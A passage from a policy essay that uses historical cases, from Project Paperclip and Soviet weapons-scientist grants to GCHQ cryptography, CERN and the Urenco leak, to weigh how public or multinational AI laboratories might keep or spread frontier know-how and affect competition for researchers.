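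The war also made recruiting much easier. It gave scientists a reason to accept isolation and long hours, and conscription supplied many of the other staff. The National War Labor Board limited pay rises across the economy, which made it harder for other employers to outbid Los Alamos. The winter after the war is probably a better guide to peacetime. By February 1946, every division leader had left. Scientists might be as willing to join an AI project in a real emergency, but the project would have to expect similar departures afterwards.

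Bomb materials were extremely scarce, so secrets could leak without giving anyone a bomb for years. In a 1965 interview published by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Oppenheimer called purifying plutonium the hardest part of the project. Advanced chips are scarce too, but companies buy them by the hundred thousand and rent them to one another, so a researcher who leaves a public AI laboratory could use its methods at the next employer within weeks.

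Finally, the government was the only buyer of bomb designs in the United States. A physicist who left Los Alamos could teach or work in industry, but no other employer there would pay for a better bomb. By contrast, more than a billion people use AI, and any company that serves them would pay for better training methods. A government could create the same conditions by banning private frontier development, but it would have to close a large industry, whereas Congress in 1946 only had to prevent one from starting.

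## Public jobs meant to keep knowledge from rivals

A government can pay experts not to work for employers it fears but cannot shut down. The United States did this with German scientists after 1945 and with former Soviet weapons scientists in the 1990s. In the decades between, British and American intelligence agencies tried to keep the most advanced cryptography among their own staff.

### German scientists after 1945

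The United States began recruiting German scientists in July 1945 under a secret programme, later known as Project Paperclip, whose declared purpose was to shorten the war against Japan. Hagmann (2023), in *Physicists as reparations?*, describes two aims: "exploitation", which meant catching up in fields where Germany was ahead, and "denial", which meant keeping researchers from the Soviet Union and other countries. Denial became the main aim as relations with Moscow grew worse.

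The United States sometimes tried to keep scientists from the Soviet Union without giving them jobs. The US Army moved 400 scientists and their families from Jena, in the Soviet zone of Germany, to Heidenheim in the American zone. A top-secret memorandum of 1949 listed Austrian citizens whom the United States wanted to stop from returning to Austria "at all costs", because Vienna lay in the middle of the Soviet zone. The list included the physicists Lise Meitner, Erwin Schrödinger and Wolfgang Pauli.

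The agency in charge also helped people whom no public laboratory wanted. Editha Karl-Kroupa, a chemist who specialised in radioactive elements, reached New York in June 1953. Most government institutes had no use for her skills or expected delays with her clearance. Officials wrote to more than 20 large companies on her behalf, and Monsanto hired her in January 1954.

Between May 1945 and December 1952, 642 foreign specialists entered the United States under Paperclip and related programmes. The historian Michael Neufeld, whom Hagmann cites, estimates that about 900 eventually came from Germany and Austria. The American archives hold about 1,700 case files, but some are for people who never left Europe.

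The Soviet Union took more people and gave them less choice. Stalin first put German specialists to work in design offices in East Germany, then decided to move them to the Soviet Union, according to Deutschlandmuseum's *Operation Ossawakim*. Officials listed 2,200 specialists in aviation, rocketry, nuclear technology and other fields (RussianSpaceWeb, *German A-4 team in Moscow*). On the night of 21 October 1946, Soviet forces rounded up about 2,300 experts and their families. About 3,000 experts went to the Soviet Union between 1945 and 1947. Only a minority had a university degree, so the headcounts are a poor measure of which side got more expertise.

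Operation Paperclip divided German expertise between the United States and the Soviet Union more than it kept that expertise from the Soviets. German rocket and aircraft research had employed large teams, so when one member went to the United States, colleagues who knew much the same things could go to the Soviet Union. Removing some of the best people may have slowed Soviet work, but it could not keep a whole field from the Soviets while they were recruiting from the same teams.

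The Americans kept many of their recruits. Of the first 16 at the army's laboratories in Fort Monmouth, New Jersey, 11 were still there 20 years later. The pay was far better than in West Germany, though not as good as in American industry. Kurt Lehovec, a Czech physicist at Fort Monmouth, asked to leave government work for a higher salary and joined the Sprague Electric Company in 1952. Seven years later he patented a way to isolate components from one another on a single chip, which became important for integrated circuits.

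Lehovec's move from an army laboratory to an American company did not harm the effort to keep his knowledge from the Soviet Union, since he was equally out of Soviet reach in either job. A public AI employer trying to calm competition between American companies would have to count the same move as a failure.

### Grants for Soviet weapons scientists

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, its weapons scientists lost much of their income. Western governments feared that some would go to work for Iran, Iraq or North Korea. In 1992 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow to pay these scientists for peaceful research at home. It began work in March 1994.

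A team at a Russian institute would propose a civilian project, perhaps on cancer drugs or reactor safety. The Russian government had to approve the proposal and certify that the scientists had worked on weapons. The funding governments then checked the proposal's scientific merit and looked for military uses. For example, American reviewers rejected a rocket designed to launch several satellites at once because it could also have launched several warheads. If a project passed, the centre paid the scientists' grants straight into their bank accounts, tax-free.

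Alessi and Lehman (1998), in *Science in the Pursuit of Peace*, report that the centre had by then funded 593 projects, worth nearly $175 million and involving 21,000 scientists and engineers. That is about $8,300 a person, including equipment.

These small sums mattered because the scientists had few alternatives. Senior weapons scientists received $20 to $22 a day for project work, when the average Russian worker earned about $4 a day, according to *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001), a report by GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress. A scientist who worked 100 days on a project would earn more than the average worker did in a year.

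Alessi and Lehman call the centre a success and credit it with preventing a mass departure of weapons scientists. But they support the programme, and the number of people it paid does not show how many would otherwise have left.

### Whether the grants kept scientists at home

Deborah Ball of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the sociologist Theodore Gerber surveyed more than 600 physicists, chemists and biologists at 20 Russian institutes. Half had received Western grants, 12 per cent had applied without success, and 38 per cent had never applied. About a fifth said they would consider working in a "rogue" state (Ball and Gerber, 2005, *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*).

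Grants appeared to make a large difference. In a lecture summarised in the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, Ball said that 12 per cent of grant holders would consider moving to Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea, compared with 25 per cent of the others. (These figures don't quite match the 21 per cent he gave for the whole sample, since half the sample was in each group and the average would be 18.5 per cent.) Grant holders were also less willing to go than scientists who had only Russian grants.

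Ball concluded that "the programs work", but the comparison can't prove that. Reviewers chose projects partly on merit, so the scientists who won grants may have had better prospects in Russia or the West anyway. Rejected applicants would make a fairer comparison, but there were only about 70, and the summary combines them with people who never applied. The State Department's science centre programme also paid for the survey, and scientists who depended on its grants had a reason to give favourable answers.

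The survey missed some of the scientists who mattered most, those at the main nuclear weapons laboratories, because Russia's Ministry of Atomic Energy refused access to its institutes. Among the scientists Ball and Gerber did survey, those with experience of weapons research were neither more nor less willing to go than the rest.

Agreeing in a survey to move to North Korea is also much easier than moving there. Glenn Schweitzer, the Moscow centre's first director, thought few weapons scientists had sold their secrets by 2000. In *Swords into Market Shares*, Schweitzer (2000) recounts that tens of thousands had left their laboratories to become traders and handymen in Russian cities. The grants may have prevented some sales, but most of those who left science were evidently trying to earn a living rather than join a foreign weapons programme.

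Stronger evidence that grants kept people in research comes from a different programme. Soon after the Soviet collapse, the financier George Soros funded grants to more than 28,000 scientists. The programme used a formula to decide who was eligible, so scientists just on either side of the threshold should have been much alike apart from the grant. Ganguli (2017), in *Saving Soviet Science*, compared them and found that a grant more than doubled a scientist's publications and made them significantly more likely to stay in science. The effects were long-lasting.

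Ganguli's result applies to scientists near the threshold when research money had almost disappeared, and most AI researchers are in the opposite position. It also covers science in general, not weapons work. A containment programme may not need scientists to stay in science, since a physicist who becomes a trader gradually forgets how to design a warhead, while a grant keeps those skills fresh and available to a later employer.

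### What the auditors found

A 2001 GAO audit found that the programme paid for only part of most scientists' time. About 6,500 senior weapons scientists worked on American-funded projects in 2000, but three-quarters of them worked 100 days or less. Only 207 worked at least 200 days of a 220-day working year. The project agreements let Russian scientists continue nuclear weapons research for their own institutes during the rest of the year, and the auditors had no right to find out what else they were doing.

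The programme's reach was uncertain too. From 1994 to 2000 the United States funded jobs for about 9,700 senior weapons scientists. The Soviet Union had left behind an estimated 30,000 to 75,000, so the jobs reached between 12 and 32 per cent of them. Four biological weapons institutes under the Russian defence ministry had never submitted a proposal.

Scientists who stayed could still pass on knowledge by teaching foreigners, which a payment to discourage emigration does not prevent. Parrish and Robinson (2000) describe "brain drain through training", in which foreigners learned weapons technology at institutes in the former Soviet Union. In July 1998 the Russian government closed a course for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg on national security grounds.

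A sister programme under the US Energy Department, which sent some of its payments through the Moscow centre, drifted further from its purpose of retiring old weapons expertise. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) examined 97 projects with complete payment records. Of their 6,453 participants, 54 per cent claimed no weapons experience, and 972 were too young to have worked on Soviet weapons. GAO did not choose the projects at random, so these proportions may not hold for the whole programme. One project had proposed a staff of 27 but paid 152 people. Officials at ten institutes said the money helped them recruit and keep younger scientists.

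Henry Sokolski, a former Pentagon official, made a similar complaint about the Moscow centre, telling a reporter that its support for weapons institutes had probably undone whatever good it did (Lincoln Daily News (2011)). His complaint seems too harsh for the early 1990s, when the institutes could barely pay their staff, but more persuasive for the years after Russia's economy recovered. By 2007 a senior Russian atomic official was telling GAO that the Energy Department's programme was no longer relevant, yet the department had no plan to end it.

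An AI programme could run into the same difficulty. A government that pays people because they might otherwise help a rival needs to know who they are, what they do with the rest of their time and when the danger has passed. Employers have an incentive to describe ordinary staff as dangerous if that brings in money.

### A secret that outsiders found for themselves

Traditional codes require two people to share a secret key before they can exchange messages. By the late 1960s, distributing keys had become a major problem for the British armed forces. In 1969, James Ellis of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, realised that only the receiver needed to hold a secret, but he had no practical method.

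Clifford Cocks, a new recruit, supplied a method of non-secret encryption in 1973. *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* (Cocks, 1973) describes how the receiver picks two prime numbers, P and Q, and sends out only their product, N. The sender turns the message into numbers, raises each to the power N, divides by N and transmits the remainder. With the tiny primes 3 and 5, N is 15. The message 2 becomes 2¹⁵, or 32,768, which leaves a remainder of 8. The receiver uses the primes to work out a second power, here 3, that reverses the process. Raising 8 to the power 3 gives 512, which leaves the original 2 as the remainder when divided by 15.

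When N is the product of two primes hundreds of digits long, an eavesdropper who sees only N has no known practical way to find those primes on an ordinary computer. Cocks's method is essentially what is now called RSA, after Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, who found it independently at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Malcolm Williamson of GCHQ worked out a related way for two people to agree on a key, which Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman later discovered at Stanford.

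| Discovery | At GCHQ | Published by academics | Head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| The idea of public-key encryption | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | 6 to 7 years |
| Encryption with two secret primes | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, 1977 | Under 4 years |
| Agreeing on a key in public | Williamson, 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | 2 to 3 years |

GCHQ succeeded completely in keeping its staff quiet. It made its claim public only in 1997, according to the US Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*, and Diffie and Hellman had known nothing of the British work. But in its last 20 years, the secrecy protected little more than the fact that GCHQ had been first.

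A government can keep a discovery from its rivals and still gain very little if its own experts underrate it. Britain seems to have made little use of its head start in public-key encryption. Schneier points out in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that the first military device to use the technique was an American secure telephone of the 1980s. Even in 1981, the NSA, GCHQ's American counterpart, wrote in a secret history that it was "not yet prepared" to treat the idea as the future. It objected that the keys were long and that a single transmission error would make a message unreadable.

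### The NSA and outside researchers

The NSA had a near-monopoly on American cryptography from the early 1950s until about 1970. It lost this position because businesses began to need codes. Banks were sending money by computer, and a 1974 privacy law required federal agencies to protect the personal records they held. Companies started to build encryption equipment, and university researchers began to study cryptography.

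The NSA regarded Diffie and Hellman's technique as classified even though they had invented it without access to any secrets, according to Corrigan-Gibbs (2014). In July 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, wrote to the engineering society that published Hellman's papers, warning that publication might break the law on arms exports. His letter did not mention his employer. According to the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), a Senate committee later found that Meyer had acted alone. Stanford's lawyer advised that publication was legal, and that October Hellman presented the work at a conference in place of two students, whom the university would have found harder to defend in court.

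The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then sought a law, similar to the Atomic Energy Act, to restrict research on codes. Congress wanted fewer Pentagon controls on trade, and the proposal failed. Inman settled for a voluntary arrangement in which researchers submitted papers to the agency before publication. It lasted about ten years and broke down, Inman said, because the uses of cryptography had multiplied.

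Funding research gave the NSA less control than one might expect. According to the agency's own history, the government paid for nearly all serious academic research on codes, but most of the officials who awarded the grants came from universities and sympathised with researchers who wanted to publish. The NSA had even reviewed and approved the grant that Rivest used to develop RSA, because the proposal was too general to raise alarm. When Adleman applied to the National Science Foundation, the NSA offered to fund the work itself. Adleman feared that his work would end up classified, protested, and eventually got the foundation's money. The NSA could not use funding to keep his work secret while another funder was willing to pay for open research.

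The NSA had more success influencing products than people. It asked IBM to shorten the key in the national encryption standard from 64 bits to 48, and persuaded it to accept 56. Each bit doubles the number of possible keys, so trying every 56-bit key takes 1/256 as long as trying every 64-bit key. Companies were reluctant to sell equipment that did not follow the standard, regardless of what the academics had published.

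Publication also did less damage than Inman feared. Foreign governments were slow to adopt the new methods, and much less of their traffic became unreadable than the agency predicted. Inman later told Corrigan-Gibbs that, if he faced the choice again, he would want to know how quickly the academics could make strong encryption available to protect companies as well as the government.

### When paying people keeps knowledge in

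GCHQ could keep its secret because, as far as anyone knows, everyone who understood it at first worked for GCHQ or an allied agency. Paperclip did not have that advantage, since thousands of Germans it did not recruit had worked in the same fields. A public AI laboratory would be between the two. It might employ everyone who knew a particular new training method, but many people elsewhere would know enough to work on the same problem.

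Pay also retains people more easily when they have few alternatives. A Russian physicist in 1995 could choose between a modest grant, work at a market stall and a risky move to a hostile country. An AI researcher who leaves a public laboratory can take a legal, respectable job at many times the salary, perhaps in the same city.

Even a laboratory that never lost a researcher could lose its secrets to independent rediscovery. Suppose each outside group has a 5 per cent chance of finding a secret method each year. With two such groups, the chance that the method is still secret after three years is 0.95⁶, or about 74 per cent. With 12 groups, roughly the number doing heavy pre-training in China, it is 0.95³⁶, or about 16 per cent. The 5 per cent is invented, and if groups share the same blind spots, more secrets would survive than this formula predicts. Hiring a few people from each group would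 not change the calculation much, because the groups would still exist.

Some knowledge is much harder to rediscover than Cocks's method, which needed only a good mathematician. Learning that a training recipe fails at full scale may take a run that costs tens of millions of dollars, and a rival without enough chips cannot repeat it. Public employment could protect such knowledge for longer than a clever idea if the people who saw the run fail stay in their public jobs.

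## Multinational laboratories and a CERN for AI

Everyone who joins a multinational laboratory has a home country to return to, which is a drawback for anyone who wants to keep know-how in one place. But people use the name "CERN for AI" for two kinds of shared laboratory, one meant to spread its discoveries and one meant to restrict access to them.

### What CERN gives away

Governments founded CERN partly to keep scientists in Europe and help unite the continent, as Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025) recall in *Building CERN for AI*. Many physicists had left for America after the Second World War. Twelve countries signed CERN's founding convention in 1953. The convention bars CERN from work for military purposes and requires it to publish its results or make them generally available.

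CERN employs about 2,700 staff, normally on contracts of up to five years, after which they can compete for a permanent post. About 12,000 visiting scientists also use its machines while universities and institutes elsewhere pay their salaries. CERN's researchers come from more than 100 nations, according to *Frontier AI initiative*, a commentary from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. Visitors help to design an experiment, build part of it, analyse the data and take what they have learned back to their departments. CERN has no reason to discourage them from leaving, because it depends on their home institutions to send the next group.

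Techniques also leave the laboratories that develop them. In 1989 Tim Berners-Lee, a British computer scientist at CERN, proposed a system for physicists to share information, which became the World Wide Web. CERN gave up its rights to the software in April 1993, and Berners-Lee moved to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology the following year. By then students and staff at the University of Illinois had written Mosaic, the browser that made the web popular, and several of them went on to build Netscape in California. European taxpayers had paid for the invention, but most of the largest companies built on it were American.

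Suppliers also learn from working with CERN. Erkko Autio and colleagues surveyed companies that sold CERN advanced technology between 1997 and 2001. Of those that replied, 38 per cent said they had developed new products as a direct result. The true share could be lower, because the companies were judging themselves and those that gained most may have been more likely to reply.

There is less evidence on people. Many doctoral students who work on CERN's experiments later leave physics for software, finance or other industries. CERN never employed most of them, so their careers are hard to follow.

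CERN loses little by letting its know-how spread, because that know-how is of little use without its equipment. A physicist who understands every part of the main accelerator cannot build another 27-kilometre ring elsewhere, and no company would pay for a better measurement of the Higgs boson. An AI training recipe, however, has immediate commercial value to any company with enough chips. An AI laboratory that copied CERN's rules would therefore spread much more valuable knowledge, and spread it faster.

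CERN also competed with other laboratories while publishing its results openly. In 1983 its physicists found the W and Z particles, which carry one of the basic forces of nature. American physicists had hoped to find them first, and that summer an official panel urged the US government to build a far larger accelerator, the Superconducting Super Collider. Congress cancelled it ten years later, after the government had spent about $2 billion, and many American physicists joined CERN's next experiments instead. Particle physics eventually gathered around one laboratory, but only after CERN's success had helped to start a rival project that then lost its political support.

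### How Urenco lost its designs

Urenco, a multinational company that enriches uranium for power stations, is the opposite of CERN in most respects. It uses secret gas centrifuges that could also make material for bombs. The centrifuges spin uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms move outwards, leaving more of the lighter ones near the centre.

Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer, brought the technology to western Europe from memory. Soviet forces captured him at the end of the war and put him to work on centrifuges with other German-speaking prisoners. They let him go home in 1956 without his notes. He rebuilt the machine at the University of Virginia, where his work was not secret. The United States soon realised how useful the machine could be to countries that wanted a bomb, and in 1960 it persuaded West Germany and the Netherlands to classify their own centrifuge research.

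In 1970 Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands signed the Treaty of Almelo, agreeing to develop centrifuges together. Each already had a national programme and brought its own designs and contractors.

In 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had studied in Germany, the Netherlands and Belgium, joined one of these contractors, an Amsterdam engineering firm called FDO that worked for the Dutch partner in Urenco. In autumn 1974 the project needed someone to translate German reports on a more advanced centrifuge into Dutch. Khan spoke both languages, so he spent about two weeks with the documents at the enrichment plant in Almelo. A colleague, Frits Veerman, grew suspicious and warned the firm. FDO moved Khan to less sensitive work in October 1975. Two months later he left for Pakistan, supposedly on holiday, and did not come back.

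Khan took centrifuge designs and the names of companies that made the parts. Pakistan used both to build an enrichment plant at Kahuta, and it tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Khan's network also sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

Urenco's multinational structure helped Khan in two ways. The partners had to share documents across languages, and translating them gave Khan, a metallurgist at a Dutch subcontractor, access to designs he would not otherwise have seen. The partners also had to trust each other's vetting, much as the United States had trusted Britain's vetting of Klaus Fuchs. Ruud Lubbers, then the Dutch economics minister and later prime minister, said in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Netherlands not to arrest Khan so that the agency could watch him. If so, the American and Dutch governments risked secrets that also belonged to Britain and West Germany.

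The Netherlands could not undo the leak. In 1983 a Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence of trying to obtain secret information, but an appeal court overturned the conviction because he had not properly received the summons. Pakistan would not have handed over a national hero in any case. An AI researcher who took a training recipe home to a government that wanted it would be equally safe from punishment.

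Stricter rules on nationality might have stopped Khan, but not Karl-Heinz Schaab, a German who had worked on centrifuges for the German contractor MAN. Around 1990 Schaab sold drawings and parts to Iraq. A German court convicted him of treason in 1999.

Pooling secrets also increases what one disloyal person can take. Suppose three countries have one design each, and each has a 10 per cent chance of losing it through an insider. If they work separately, they can expect to lose 0.3 designs between them. If they share everything but keep their separate sites and staff, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent. Any leak may expose all three designs, so the expected loss could rise to 0.81. To be no more dangerous than separate programmes, the joint venture would need an overall chance of a leak of 10 per cent or less, the same as for a single country.

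A shared laboratory might achieve that if it worked at one well-guarded site with one vetting office. Urenco, by contrast, had plants in all three countries and many subcontractors, and Khan never worked for Urenco itself. Still, very few of the thousands of people with access to centrifuge secrets are known to have sold them, which is a good record by ordinary commercial standards. It was not good enough for weapons technology, where one leak can supply several governments.

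### Why an international authority would do research

The United States had considered a much more ambitious arrangement in 1946. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, led a committee on the international control of atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public electricity company, led its panel of consultants, which included J. Robert Oppenheimer and three experienced industrial managers. Their work became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

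The consultants first considered having countries promise not to build bombs and an international agency send inspectors to check. They rejected this largely because they thought the agency would struggle to recruit good scientists. Inspectors would have to understand the latest science to recognise a suspicious experiment, but a good scientist would find it dull to spend years looking for other people's violations. With weaker staff, the agency's knowledge would fall out of date, and governments with better scientists could deceive it.

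They instead proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium mines, run the plants that could make bomb material and carry out leading research, including research on explosives. This work would attract able scientists and teach them what to look for during inspections. National governments and companies could use atomic energy in less dangerous ways, such as making radioactive isotopes for medicine. Inspection would also be simpler. Because only the Authority could lawfully run an enrichment plant, inspectors who found anyone else's plant would not need to decide whether its owner had peaceful intentions.

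The consultants expected the Authority to spread some knowledge, because it could not recruit internationally without sharing American secrets. They relied on its control of uranium and plants to make that knowledge less dangerous, and they wanted the plants distributed among countries so that no government could seize them all. If a country seized the plants on its territory, the others would be alarmed, and they would have their own plants and perhaps a year to respond.

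Nobody tested the plan. Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations in June 1946, adding penalties that no country could veto. The Soviet Union, which was already working on its own bomb, rejected it.

Later experience supports only part of the argument about staff. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which began work in 1957, has found competent inspectors without doing weapons research. It failed to discover Iraq's secret programme before the 1991 Gulf War, but its inspectors were then mostly limited to sites Iraq had declared, so better scientists might not have found it either. Nuclear inspectors deal with reactors and centrifuges whose basic design changes slowly. The consultants' argument seems stronger for AI, which changes so quickly that someone who left frontier work three years ago would struggle to recognise what matters today.

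A laboratory that does leading AI research to attract good people also produces the knowledge it is supposed to control. The Acheson-Lilienthal plan resolved this problem by forbidding everyone else to do the dangerous work, but most plans for a CERN for AI include no such ban.

### Europe's detailed blueprint

Several of the early European plans aimed to help European researchers catch up and to produce AI that people could trust, and had little to do with secrecy. *Towards a European Large Scale Initiative on Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, 2024) describes a proposal from the European Commission's scientific advisers for a "CERN for AI in Science" and a longstanding campaign by a confederation of European AI laboratories for an "AI moonshot".

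Petropoulos and colleagues, writing for the Centre for Future Generations, described in much more detail how such an institution would work. They proposed spending €30–35 billion in its first three years. The first members would be EU countries and their close partners in the European Economic Area, along with trusted outsiders such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Other countries might join later with less access to sensitive technology. Member governments would keep ultimate control, with advice from two independent boards of experts.

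Outside organisations would do much of the laboratory's research. The blueprint borrows from ARPA, the American defence research agency now called DARPA, which employs few researchers. Programme directors would spend three months refining a plan and defending it to independent experts. If they succeeded, they could award grants to universities and companies with little interference. This might produce excellent research, but it would remove hardly anyone from the talent race, since the researchers would stay with their current employers. European AI companies could well respond to the grants by spending more of their own money on research, as defence contractors did in the study by Moretti and colleagues.

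The blueprint's in-house teams are closer to public employment. They would do the work that needs long collaboration or secrecy, such as training large general models and some cybersecurity research. Petropoulos and colleagues divide programmes into two security tiers. Lower-tier programmes would usually work with outside partners, while those in the upper tier would almost always stay inside the laboratory and have very limited contact with outsiders.

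This is a sensible compromise between CERN and Urenco, but it depends on predicting which research will turn out to be dangerous. The laboratory's leaders would assign each programme to a tier when its three-month trial ended. If a team at a partner university later found a much cheaper way to train frontier models, the leaders could move the programme to the upper tier, but the university's staff and students would already know the method. America's Restricted Data rule avoids this problem for nuclear weapons because it applies from the moment of discovery, but a similar rule for AI would end most of the open collaboration that Petropoulos and colleagues want.

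They also plan for the laboratory's models to become less open as they become more capable:

- At first the laboratory would publish its models, so that small companies could build on them.
- If a model was too dangerous to publish, approved companies could obtain its weights under licence in return for funding.
- For the most dangerous models, the laboratory would keep the weights and let customers use the system only through its own computers.

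Each step would restrict who could copy the finished model, but the staff would still remember how they made it. Programmes would last five to seven years, after which the laboratory would focus on getting the results into use, often through partners or new companies. The researchers would be the people best qualified to found those companies, so their leaving to do so would count as a success, although Urenco would have regarded it as a security problem.

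The blueprint also abandons CERN's ban on military work. It builds on an earlier study, the Centre for Future Generations' *CERN for AI*, which argues that the laboratory would help Europe respond to threats such as cyberwarfare. Governments therefore have more reason to fund the laboratory, though its work also becomes a more attractive target for theft by foreign intelligence agencies.

Petropoulos and colleagues want a laboratory that could one day help advance the world's most capable AI systems, and they do not intend to slow the race. They accept that the laboratory would have to offer competitive pay. With €10 billion or more a year, it could bid seriously against American companies for researchers. However, at least a quarter of its spending on computing and staff would go to fundamental safety research on making AI reliable and understanding how it reaches its answers. Competitors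 could use any published results to make their own systems safer, although understanding a model better can also help its developers make it more capable.

### One laboratory for the whole world

Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a much stricter arrangement in 2023. Their Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, would be the only institution allowed to develop the most advanced AI. It would be highly secure and focus on safety, and its member governments would enforce a moratorium on everyone else's largest training runs. Companies could continue to work on less powerful AI, which makes up most of the industry. The proposal closely resembles the Acheson-Lilienthal plan, with computing power in place of uranium.

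MAGIC would end the bidding for frontier researchers in every member country, just as a single national project would end it within one country. It would also remove the fear that a rival might finish first. No other multinational design would slow the race for talent nearly as much. But MAGIC would work only if the United States and China both joined, and neither has shown much interest in giving up its own developers.

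Even if they did join, MAGIC would concentrate the work more than the know-how. Member governments would probably insist on places for their own citizens, to share in the benefits and to make sure nobody was cheating. Suppose only two countries have frontier developers at the start, and ten countries each send 30 researchers to the consortium. If the agreement collapses five years later, all ten will have a team that knows how to build the most advanced AI, and any of them with enough chips could start a national project. Britain built its atomic bomb in much this way, with people who had come home from Los Alamos.

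The consortium could limit the damage by compartmentalising the work by nationality, but member governments might suspect that the others had received the important parts. It could also recruit people individually and keep them for whole careers, as international civil servants, but they would still be free to go home if the consortium closed. MAGIC therefore depends less on its staff rules than on continued control of chips, which would help at that point only if it survived the agreement's collapse.

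Researchers whom the consortium did not hire would be a more immediate problem. The moratorium would stop the usual work of many frontier researchers at once. Most would presumably find other jobs in AI, but a government outside the agreement could offer the rest a chance to continue their frontier work, and it would face far less competition for them than any employer does now.

### How the designs compare

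| Design | Openness | Members | Can rivals continue? | Staff terms and leaving | Likely effect on diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | Publishes its results | 25 countries | Yes | Mostly visitors whom home institutions pay; staff often on five-year contracts; free to leave | Spreads know-how widely |
| Urenco | Secret | Britain, Germany, the Netherlands | Yes | Company and contractor staff; secrecy duties hard to enforce abroad | Limits it, but one leak can be very serious |
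| Acheson-Lilienthal authority | Gradual release of information | Meant for all countries | Not in dangerous work | International staff doing leading research; no lawful rival to join | Spreads knowledge but restricts the means to use it |
| Blueprint by Petropoulos and colleagues | Open lower tier, closed upper tier | EU countries and close partners | Yes | Competitive pay; programmes of five to seven years, then often new companies | Spreads most research; delays the spread of the rest |
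| MAGIC | Closed | Needs all leading AI countries | No, above a set level of computing | No lawful frontier employer to join in a member country | Keeps know-how from outsiders but spreads it among members |
| European Future AI Initiative | Open science | Seven founding countries, with the European Commission | Yes | Good pay and scientific freedom promised for its apparent forerunner | Spreads know-how, partly through new companies |

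Exclusivity appears to matter more than multinational membership. CERN and Urenco had opposite policies on secrecy, but people could leave either and use what they knew elsewhere. The two designs that would stop this rely on a ban covering everyone outside the laboratory, and no government has adopted either.

### New European programmes

The laboratories that governments have started to fund since 2025 resemble CERN more than MAGIC. Their funders are middle powers, rich and technically capable countries that have fallen behind the United States and China in AI.

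In November 2025 the European Commission began a pilot of RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, which *Commission launches ‘Resource for AI Science in Europe’* (European Commission, 2025) describes as a virtual institute that brings together resources for developing AI and using it in science. A virtual institute need not move researchers from their current employers, so it has little direct effect on the talent race, though it could persuade some to stay in Europe. In a submission on RAISE, the Centre for Future Generations argues that European universities produce exceptional AI researchers but spread their resources too widely, which drives people to Silicon Valley, London and Beijing.

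Germany chose to create competitors through SPRIND, its agency for breakthrough innovation, which is running a contest to build up to three frontier AI laboratories from scratch. The Next Web's *SPRIND opens applications for €125M competition* reports that applicants should try to find the next major approach to AI instead of catching up with OpenAI. The three winners could receive up to €1 billion in further funding. According to the organisers, Next Frontier, ten teams have been working since July 2026, sharing €125 million over 24 months without having to give up equity.

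That is an average of €6.25 million a year for each team, enough to hire a handful of people at American frontier pay. The later funding could make a larger difference. If the contest succeeds, up to three more laboratories will be recruiting frontier researchers, and the public money will have made the talent race slightly more intense.

### The European Future AI Initiative

On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission. They intend it to be an open, non-profit research laboratory funded by governments and companies. According to the French presidency's announcement, *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), EFAI will take on projects that are too long-term for venture capital and need more computing power and engineering than universities can provide.

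EFAI will start with more than €1 billion. Its founding private partners, including the German technology company Schwarz Digits and the American chipmaker AMD, have committed €800 million over five years. Participating countries also plan to provide 100 million hours of AI chip time each year. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* gives the second quarter of 2027 as the expected start.

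The laboratory appears to have grown out of the European Frontier AI initiative, which France, Germany and the Commission announced in November 2025. By January 2026, 30 top researchers had backed the initiative, according to an internal document described by Bertuzzi (2026) for the news service MLex. At that time, the launch was due in late March. In February, Bertuzzi (2026) reported that the organisers had not yet settled the laboratory's funding, location or leadership.

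More than a year passed between the first announcement and the formal launch, and the work will start several months after that. By comparison, Google's four Gemini 4 releases this autumn took about five weeks. A multinational laboratory has to satisfy several governments before it can hire anyone, so it will tend to start late. The Commission has promised to fast-track approval of the legal consortium through which the countries will take part.

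The terms EFAI offers will determine whether it can compete for staff. The organisers of the earlier initiative listed "competitive salaries, scientific freedom", efficient computing and unusual data among the things the laboratory would need. The Centre for Future Generations agreed but added that all of these are becoming more expensive. Support from 30 eminent researchers helps a new institution's reputation, but a professor can back a laboratory without giving up a university chair or a company salary to work there.

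Spread over five years, €1 billion is €200 million a year. If EFAI spent half of that on staff and matched what Anthropic spends on its average employee, roughly €1.2 million a year, it could afford about 80 people. At €300,000 each, including pensions and other costs, it could afford more than 300. That would be enough for a laboratory of respectable size, but few people with an offer from a frontier company would join it for the money.

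If EFAI did hire 80 frontier-quality researchers in a market of 3,000, pay would rise by about 4 per cent, assuming the elasticities from the earlier example in which companies fight hardest to keep their staff (0.5 for supply and 0.1 for demand). Companies would lose only about 13 people, because higher pay would draw the other 67 into the field. The real effect should be even smaller, since some of EFAI's staff will probably come from universities and do work that frontier companies are not hiring for.

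EFAI's choice of research should also reduce direct competition for staff. The Élysée says EFAI will look beyond large language models. Early plans for the Frontier AI initiative included systems that control robots and "world models", which learn to predict how an environment will behave. EFAI may therefore have less need for the few people who can lead the pre-training of a language model, whom companies pay the most. But if one of these alternatives works, companies will want the people who developed it.

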